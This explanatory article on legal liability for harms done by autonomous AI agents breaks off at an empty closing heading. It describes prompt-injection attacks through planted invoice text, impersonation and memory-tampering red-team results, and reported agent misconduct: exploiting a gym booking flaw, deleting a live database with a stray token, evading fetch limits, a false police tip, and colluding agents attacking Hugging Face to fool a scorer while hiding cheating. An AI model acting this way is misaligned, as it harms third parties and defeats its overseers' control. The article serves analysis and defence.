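# Liability for harm done by autonomous AI agents on a user's behalf, and whether such harm is accident or misuse

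## What are the agents, the harms and the parties?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human supervision. People use agents to pay bills, book appointments, shop, answer mail and write software. Sometimes an agent working for a user defrauds or otherwise harms someone else, although the user didn't want it to. Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. According to an article in Solicitors Journal, no comprehensive liability regime for agents exists yet. Lawyers in the United States, England and the European Union therefore mostly work with rules that courts and legislatures made for people, companies and manufactured goods.

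### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Most agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can explain how to book a flight but cannot book one. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a chatbot's mistakes affect the world only through a person who reads the output and acts on it. An agent can act without that person because ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model the user's goal and whatever the agent has just read, such as an inbox or a web page. The model's output names the next action, and the software carries it out by calling a tool, such as a browser or a payment service, then returns the result to the model as text. An agent that pays household bills might repeat this loop dozens of times between opening the mailbox and confirming the last transfer, and its user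 may see only the final message.

Definitions of "agent" vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did not try to settle on one. It surveyed 30 widely used products that had four traits: they work with little oversight, pursue broad goals by splitting them into smaller ones, change things outside the conversation, and cope with instructions that leave much unsaid. To meet the second requirement, a product only had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step direction. Supervision varied a good deal among the products that qualified. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for the user's approval at a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser carried on alone once given a task.

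What an agent can do depends on its tool access, meaning the accounts, credentials and programs it can use. A user who hands over a password or a payment card also delegates authority, and the shop or bank may not notice that an agent is acting in the user's place. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six products identified themselves to websites much as a person's Chrome browser would.

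ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, gives the company's "Dots" agents a payment token in place of the user's card number. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user still checks the items and the total and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, but OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time. Visa is already enthusiastic about agents that pay without human approval, as Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*. An approval screen is often the user's last chance to catch a mistake, and without one, a mistake may go unnoticed until someone has lost money.

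A user can delegate to an agent only the permissions that the user has. In March 2026 a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging in to Amazon accounts at the account holders' direction. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, the court's reason was that the account holders had agreed to the access but Amazon had not.

### The four parties

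The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer builds the model into an agent and offers or runs it. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task and on whose behalf it acts. A third party is anyone outside these relationships whom the agent harms.

One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains the GPT models and offers ChatGPT Agent. The roles are split for HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build office agents. OpenAI is the developer, because Breeze runs only on its models. HubSpot supplies the software around the model, and each business customer decides what its agents do and whether a person must approve their actions, so HubSpot and the customer share the deployer's role. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product in which neither side fully sees or controls what the other has put in. Many other deployers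 also depend on an outside developer, since almost all of the 30 products rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Several parties shape what one agent does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes nested instructions, in which the developer sets limits, partly through a system prompt (standing text that accompanies every request), and the user then adds the task. The agent may also pass work on. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), imagines an agent that distributes one task across thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

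### Four cases

In *the hijacked agent*, a bill-paying agent opens an invoice in which a criminal has hidden an instruction to send money to a new account. The agent follows the instruction as if its user had written it and sends the money. This kind of attack is known as prompt injection. The money is the user's, so the user is the first victim, but the supplier with the unpaid invoice or the bank may bear part of the loss.

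In *the overreaching agent*, a user asks for a place in a full gym class, and the agent breaks into the booking system to get it. The case is based on a real episode. In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a man's AI assistant had found a flaw in his gym's system and reserved classes far beyond the permitted window. The system also let one customer cancel another's booking, and the agent used this to remove a stranger from a waiting list. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice saying that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026). According to AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), the model was Anthropic's Claude and the agent platform was OpenClaw, so the model and the platform came from different developers.

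Accounts differ on how innocent the man's request was. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the removal came after he asked to move up the list. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that no legitimate feature allowed this, so the user had in effect asked for the trick. But The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* cites ABC's finding that the first cancellation happened before he had asked for anything. It also reports a third opinion, that the gym's badly protected system was at fault. In the plain version of the case, the user asks only for the class.

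In *the careless instruction*, a hypothetical from Krook, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent runs a fraudulent pyramid scheme. The agent writes the plan, hires people through a freelance site to set up a company and organise meetings, and has the scheme running within weeks, to the user's shock. Unlike the gym member, who asked for something specific and lawful, this user named only a result and set no limits on how to reach it, so he is easier to blame.

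In *the criminal order*, the user asks for the fraud. If the developer's safeguards block the request, the user may try to trick the model into bypassing them, which is called jailbreaking. People already give agents such orders. Krook cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese hackers had jailbroken Claude and used it to plan and run attacks on thirty targets, a small number of which succeeded. The people who lose their savings may suffer the same harm whether the user ordered the fraud or caused it with a careless instruction, but the user's intent differs.

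### What a victim has to prove

If the stranger who lost her place on the waiting list brings an ordinary civil claim against the user, she has to show that several things are each more likely than not to be true.

- Duty: the law required the user to take care not to harm people in her position.
- Breach: he fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, for instance by giving an agent free run of a booking account and never looking at what it did.
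- Factual causation: she would have kept her place but for his conduct.
- Legal causation: the link between his conduct and her loss is close enough to justify making him pay. Harm that nobody could have foreseen usually fails this test, and a later act by someone else, often a criminal, can break the link. Lawyers call that an intervening act, and the planted invoice in the hijacked agent is a candidate.
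- Damages: she suffered a loss that the law compensates, and the court can put a figure on it.

A missed gym class is worth almost nothing, so anyone is unlikely to sue over one. The victims of a pyramid scheme would have real losses, but these would mostly be pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are much less willing to award compensation in negligence for this kind of loss than for a physical injury such as a broken leg.

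Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A victim who has no contract with the defendant usually sues in negligence. The Solicitors Journal article asks what reasonable care could mean for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot reliably predict, and there is no settled answer.

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was. English judges have long applied it when some dangerous things escape from a person's land, and common-law courts may apply it to the keepers of wild animals. Supporters of extending it to AI expect that victims would be compensated more reliably, while critics object that it would treat careful and careless firms alike.

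Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software and AI systems as products and does not require claimants to prove fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that strict product liability in the UK remains largely confined to physical goods.

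Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as when an employer is liable for the wrong of an employee. It fits AI agents badly because it requires a wrongdoer who could be liable, and an AI agent can't be. An employer may still be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work.

Contract is a separate source of liability. Developers, deployers and users often agree among themselves who pays for what, but a third party has no such agreement to rely on. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce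 concluded English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime.

### Guilt, and why nobody can sue the agent

A civil claim is a private demand, usually for money. The state brings a criminal case to seek punishment, and it has to meet a higher standard of proof. Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

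In the case of the careless instruction, Krook concludes that no one may be guilty of a crime. The user and the developer intended no crime, and the hired helpers may not have known of one. When a shorter version of his argument, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader replied that the user was still "almost certainly going to be civilly liable". That is too confident, because a victim suing in negligence would have to prove that the user was careless. But the reader was right to separate civil from criminal liability, because a court can order someone to pay for a harm that no one intended.

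An AI agent cannot be convicted or sued, because it is not a legal person. Only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe duties, own property or pay damages. The word "agent" can mislead, because in law it means a person who has agreed to act for another. Riedl and Desai stress that such a person can face financial and even criminal penalties for exceeding that authority, but software cannot be penalised in this way.

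Courts therefore look to the people and companies that build or use the machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had made trades at about 250 times the market price, and the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose mistake counted. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. Those programs were deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, so the case is a weaker guide to agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. California's statute AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI itself caused the harm, though a victim must still prove the rest of the claim.

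### Accident and misuse

In everyday speech, an accident is a harm that nobody intended, and misuse is the deliberate use of a thing for a bad end. Riedl and Desai make a similar distinction between an "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes, and a "bad tool", which helps a malicious user do damage faster and on a larger scale. One of their examples of an errant tool is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. By these definitions, the gym booking and the unintended pyramid scheme look like accidents, and the criminal order is plainly misuse. The hijacked agent is harder to classify because the criminal who planted the instruction intended the harm, but the user whose agent made the payment did not. Scholars disagree about which category such cases belong in.

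Whether the harm is classed as accident or misuse may matter less to the victim than compensation. Each of the four cases raises the questions of what kind of harm occurred and who should pay for it.

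## How can an attacker make a user's agent commit fraud?

In the case of the hijacked agent, the criminal never learns the user's password. He only needs to put the right words into something the agent will read, such as an email, an invoice or a web page. This technique, called prompt injection, lets an outsider choose the goal and use the agent's access to pursue it, whereas in the gym booking the agent broke rules with no attacker involved.

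### One stream of text

Each time an agent's software calls the model, it sends the deployer's instructions, the user's task and whatever the agent has just read as one long piece of text. The software marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than text in, say, an invoice. But the markers are text too, and training makes the model likely to follow them, not guaranteed to. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that because the model processes both instructions and data as tokens, or small chunks of text, prompt injection is a structural feature that developers cannot simply patch.

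Web programmers faced a similar problem decades ago, when visitors typed database commands into forms that asked for their names. Programmers largely solved it by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This fix isn't available for language models, which receive instructions and other text through the same channel.

An attacker may need only white letters on a white background to hide the planted text. The attacker also doesn't need to choose a victim. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one successful email sent to a thousand inboxes can hijack every agent that summarises it.

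### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy used the name for a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system folder that held the billing records, but ordinary users could not. Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output, though, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

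An agent with a payment account is a deputy of this kind. The bank checks the login or payment token, which is genuine. The request comes from the user's own account, through software the user authorised, and perhaps from the user's own computer, so checks for a stolen password or an unfamiliar device may not catch the fraud. The payment is fraudulent because the attacker chose the payee, which a valid login doesn't show. A shop has the same problem when a hijacked agent orders goods for delivery to a stranger's address.

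### From the invoice to the payment

Several parties have a chance to stop the hijacked agent before the money is gone.

| What happens | Who could stop it, and how |
|---|---|
| A criminal emails the user an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a new account. | The email provider, by filtering the message. The supplier, by securing its mailbox, if the criminal sent the invoice from there. |
| The agent opens the invoice, and its software passes the text to the model. | The deployer, by removing text that a human reader could not see or by scanning for planted instructions. |
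| The model's output names a payment to the criminal's account. | The developer, by training the model to ignore instructions in documents. |
| The agent's software prepares the payment. | The deployer, by blocking payees the user has not approved. The user, by setting a low spending limit. |
| An approval screen appears, if the product has one. | The user, by comparing the account number with earlier invoices. The deployer, by showing the true account details instead of the agent's description of them. |
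| The bank sends the money. | The user's bank, by checking the payee's name against the account or delaying a first payment to a new payee. |
| The criminal moves the money on. | The receiving bank, by freezing the account in time. |

The agent may then report that it has paid the bill, and the user may not find out that the supplier wasn't paid until the supplier sends a reminder. If the product pays without asking, the user's only protection is the limits set beforehand. The developer has to train the model before the invoice exists. Payments law separately determines whether the bank must refund the user.

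### Strangers' orders and false identities

Attackers can sometimes give an agent instructions openly. In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, the platform behind the gym booking, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server where its owner and other people could message it. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files. They had no bank account, so the study tested whether attackers could take control of agents but not whether they could steal money.

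The agents carried out most requests from people with no authority over them, as long as the request did not look harmful. One tester invented a deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, declined when a tester asked for the Social Security number in an email. When the tester asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied it with the Social Security number, bank account details and medical details included, all of which a fraudster could use.

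Testers could sometimes manipulate Ash by impersonating its owner. One tester changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and the trick failed, but it worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. The tester then got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and settings and to reassign administrator access. Later, another tester used the same trick to feed Ash a made-up emergency about a man planning violence, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. A real person named in such an email might well have a claim for defamation.

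In the test closest to the hijacked agent, a tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server on a web page the tester could still edit, and to keep a link to it in memory. The tester later added "holidays" with special rules, and after a reminder to check the date, Ash tried to make other agents shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the tester had put their names in a table of banned members. The owner had approved none of this, and the owner's instructions had not changed.

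Other attacks failed. One agent did not act on instructions that a tester had encoded, placed inside an image or disguised as administrator commands. Agents also declined to forge an email's sender and to alter stored messages. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. A careful owner would therefore have avoided some of these failures, but keeping strangers out of the chat does not prevent an attack through an invoice that the agent has to read.

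### Thefts outside the laboratory

Criminals have tried these methods on personal agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that security researchers found 500 posts there with hidden instructions meant to make agents transfer funds. Some variants planted an instruction in an agent's memory to take effect later, which makes the theft harder to trace. Other criminals offered malicious "skills" (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) that stole data and drained wallets. One of these skills reached the platform's front page.

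MacCleery writes that people lost money but gives no total, and her article is an opinion piece that relays other people's findings. It is decent evidence that thefts happened but poor evidence of how many there were. Blame may also fall differently for a malicious skill than for a poisoned invoice, because the user chose to install the skill and its distributor had a chance to vet it.

A hijacked agent can also harm people other than its user. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI tested it on a real vending machine that an AI agent ran for the company Andon Labs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new $100 item at that price and cancel another customer's order. In a real attack, the business would have lost money on the underpriced goods, and the customer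 whose order was cancelled would have been harmed as a third party.

### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates vary widely between models. *FrontierBreach*, a test that the security vendor PromptArmor published in November 2026, planted attacks in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, with five tries at each test. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They succeeded 91.4% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against the newer Grok 4.7. The margins of error for the three lowest rates are about two to four percentage points, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 may be due to chance. PromptArmor built the test from attacks designed to work on the best models, so these rates don't show how often an average scam email would succeed.

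Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, show how much the setting matters.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without injection defences | With injection defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on coding, tool use and screen control | 1 | 0.1% | not tested |
| The same attacks | 15 | 1.0% | not tested |
| Coding, against an attacking program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
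| Controlling a computer through its screen, against a similar program | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic considers the coding test harsher than real life, since a criminal usually can't practise on the exact system he will attack. A separate safeguard, which screens for dangerous cyber requests, had diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This is encouraging about Fable 5.1, but customers get both models, so their risk depends on the combined rate.

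The zero for web browsing also needs some caution, because Anthropic's testers wrote those attacks against an older model and then reused them. An attacker who adapts to the defence usually does better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of one Anthropic product in which no attacks succeeded, and a single researcher who later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

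Not every developer publishes such figures. VentureBeat notes that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure for it. A business choosing a model for its agents may have to rely on outside tests like PromptArmor's.

### Why a low rate can still mean many losses

If a criminal sends a poisoned $500 invoice to 100,000 bill-paying agents and the attack works 0.1% of the time, the single-attempt rate in the table, an average of 100 agents will pay. The criminal would collect $50,000 for little more than the cost of sending email. The true rate could be lower, because Anthropic's 0.1% comes from testing attacks already known to work on many models, without the injection defences. It could be far higher for a weaker model.

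The average also doesn't show how clustered the losses might be. Agents built on the same model are likely to fail on the same text, so a single invoice might fool almost none of them or thousands in an afternoon.

An attacker can also raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly on a single target. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on that model, released in late 2025, worked 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts are evidently not independent. Attacks succeed quickly on some tasks but fail on others however often the attacker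 tries. Ten attempts still made success about seven times as likely as one.

Perhaps every agent fails at something if attacked enough times. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest with 50 everyday agents, including shopping assistants and financial advisers. Testers made more than two million attempts to get the agents to break their deployers' rules and succeeded against all 50. A real criminal has fewer chances than a contestant because, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, a criminal can avoid much of that risk by sending one email to each of many people.

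### What the defences cost

Developers no longer expect to stop every attack inside the model. According to TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved" in December 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI assumed that attackers would mislead some agents and focused on limiting the damage.

Scanners are the easiest defence to add because they don't restrict what the agent can do. Anthropic's "probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the coding test, they cut the attack success rate from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. In the screen-control test, the rate was already low and the probes didn't change it. Scanners can also raise false alarms, and a deployer that makes them stricter will interrupt more legitimate work.

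**Limited permissions** reduce what an attacker gains from hijacking an agent. The programmer Simon Willison, whom MacCleery cites, warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these makes theft much harder. An agent that only summarises the news doesn't need private data, but a bill-paying agent needs all three, so its deployer can only narrow them, for instance by setting a list of approved payees and a monthly cap. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model has been fooled. They are less convenient for the user, because each new supplier needs a manual step.

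The limits also have to be sensible. The attack on the vending machine complied with its minimum price, but that minimum was $0.50, too low to protect a $100 item. And if the agent can edit the list of payees, as the OpenClaw agents could edit their own instructions, an attacker may get it to add a name.

**Confirmation** requires the user to approve a payment before the agent makes it. This would stop the hijacked agent if the user noticed the unfamiliar account number. However, people who see the same approval box many times a day tend to stop reading it, and an agent that asks about everything saves little time. A compromise is to ask only about new payees and large sums. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an automatic check has by default replaced the questions the agent used to ask its user since mid-August 2026. Anthropic's tests measure what the agent does, not how often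 a person would catch a false payee.

**Separating trusted from untrusted text** addresses the cause of the problem most directly. In its weak form, the software labels the invoice as untrusted and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. The model still reads everything in one stream, so an attacker's text may override the label. In a stricter design, one model plans the payment from the user's request without seeing the invoice. A second model, with no tools, reads the invoice and may return only an amount, a due date and an account number. Ordinary code then compares the account number with the supplier's record.

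With the strict design, a planted sentence cannot start a new action, but a false account number can still come through as data, so the check against the supplier's record remains essential. The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Users often want an agent to act on what it reads, as when a colleague's email asks to move a meeting to Thursday, and an agent that never takes instructions from email has to go back to the user first.

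## Why do agents break rules unprompted, and why do the harms repeat?

An agent can harm outsiders even when nobody has planted anything in what it reads. In the gym case, the agent broke into the booking system because that was a way to finish the job.

### Training that rewards finished tasks

Developers train models to work as agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. For a programming task, the checker may just run the code against a set of tests. Code that only outputs the answers the tests expect can then score as well as code that solves the problem. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a passing score. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a common problem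 in training and evaluations.

Shortcuts have the greatest advantage when a task has no honest solution, because every honest attempt scores zero and any trick with some chance of passing does better on average. For example, if a gym class is fully booked, the agent should tell the user so, but training that rewarded only completed bookings would never reinforce that answer.

Users also want an agent that doesn't give up at the first error message, so developers train agents to persist. OpenAI's report describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment, the gap between what people want from a system and what it does. An agent may receive a fault and a refusal in much the same form. For example, trying another route is helpful when a web page has crashed but trespass when the page is closed to the public, and both pages can return a line of error text.

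Punishing the shortcuts during training doesn't reliably remove them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read agents' reasoning and training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

### Unstated limits and spare credentials

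The agent in the gym case was told only that the man wanted a place in a class. It wasn't told that the gym wanted members to book within its time limit, or that the stranger wanted to keep her place in the queue. A human assistant would have known both without being told. The Australian Signals Directorate had already warned in its guidance on agents that they may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective, and it presented the gym booking as an example. Users can't solve this by writing longer instructions, because few people would think to add "and don't cancel anyone else's booking".

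An agent that meets an obstacle can do more damage if it finds a credential that nobody meant it to use. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a credentials problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the hosting company, Railway, also let it delete data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had wanted only a working test system. Customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

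Several parties had left access open at PocketOS, but some agents get around restrictions that someone set deliberately. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tool for fetching web pages, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

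The report's remaining category is sensitive forms that Claude submitted when it shouldn't have. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about a killing. The model had no obstacle to overcome and treated a real form as practice material, producing a false tip that neither Anthropic nor the police wanted.

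Anthropic found a similar error when it examined its more serious security incidents in September. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning may be less of a danger with a customer's agent, which rarely has reason to think its surroundings are fake. But an agent can be reckless even when it knows its surroundings are real, and the PocketOS deletion looks like a case of this.

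### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of test problems, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. The agents ran their own code on its servers and moved further into its systems.

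For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why agents break rules unprompted. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They took no payment, but OpenAI limited the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report.

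The trouble usually started with agents that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's first disclosure, had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that this motive mattered less, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

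These motives come from the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what drives a model's behaviour. In that reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating. Clearer instructions might have saved the stranger's place on the waiting list, but they would probably have done little to prevent this attack. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tried to falsify records, they were trying to deceive the scorer.

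OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's test agents served no outside user, so we can't tell from these incidents how often a customer's agent would do such things, or how much a careful customer could have prevented. The Hugging Face case is also unusual because the task was itself a hacking exercise and the main model was an unreleased one that the investigators call "highly persistent". Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

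The incidents show that an agent can harm an outsider even when there is no attacker and nobody at the company wants the result. The Philadelphia case is probably the better guide to consumer products, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small commercial model filling in web pages. The gym and PocketOS cases are better guides still, because each agent was working for a user.

### How often agents cross a line

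*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, published by Li and colleagues in December 2025, tested 12 models on 40 simulated work tasks, each tied to a performance target. The models' rates of breaking legal, ethical or safety limits ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% of runs, with nine of the twelve between 30% and 50%. Each task had one version that ordered the model to produce the result and another that only applied pressure through the target. The rates combine both versions, so they don't measure unprompted rule-breaking alone.

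Monitoring produces much lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes results from both tests and monitoring. In one set of coding tests, the rate of destructive actions was 18 to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40 to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. Those tests used "prefill", in which testers write the beginning of the model's output themselves. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

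The two figures measure different things. Testers build scenarios in which a model gains something by breaking a rule, to find out whether it will ever do so. Anthropic says its simulated case studies are meant to find concrete examples of abstract dangers, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change, so that developers can measure them. Most real errands give an agent nothing to gain by breaking a rule. Even at Hugging Face, the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

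Monitoring can understate the problem, though. It misses violations the monitor doesn't catch, and it measures the rate per response, while a single task may take dozens of responses. At 0.01% per response, a task with fifty responses would have up to a 0.5% chance of at least one violation. Customers' instructions may also be vaguer than a laboratory's, and few customers read the log. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing the total number of tasks. It seems that current agents will sometimes break rules while working for ordinary users, probably in a small share of tasks, but nobody has published a reliable figure for that share.

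### Identical copies

Harms from overreach, like losses from a poisoned invoice, can cluster among users of the same model. If fifty members of one gym had used the same assistant, each copy might have found the same flaw and taken other members' places. Fifty human assistants would be unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same week.

Some simple statistics show why this matters. Suppose 10,000 firms each run an agent with a 0.1% chance of a harmful error in a given month. On average, ten firms will have one. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is about 3, and a month with more than twenty errors is rare. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

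np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of agents and p the chance of an error. With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 32. The average is still ten, but many months may pass with hardly any errors before one arrives with a hundred. A deployer that could easily pay ten claims a month might not survive that one.

A small change to shared software can set off such a month. One of Vaid's experiments gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, and 4 of 68 agents cheated. A similar group received instructions with an added sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. A deployer that added a sentence like this to its standing instructions would change the behaviour of every customer's agent at once. A correction to the model or its instructions also reaches every copy.

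### Speed and late discovery

Agents can also repeat a harm many times before anyone looks. Within four hours, the agents in OpenAI's test had a cheat that worked on all their tasks, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours of its first successful step. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack.

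Small harms may take longer to come to light than large ones. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Because Anthropic runs the model and keeps its records, it is much more likely than a private user to notice a form that an agent submitted unprompted. The victim may not know either. For example, someone who loses a place on a class waiting list because of an agent will probably blame high demand.

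Discovering the harm quickly doesn't always help. The agent in the gym case could not put the stranger back on the list, and at PocketOS the damage was complete before a person could have read a warning.

### Agents that copy each other

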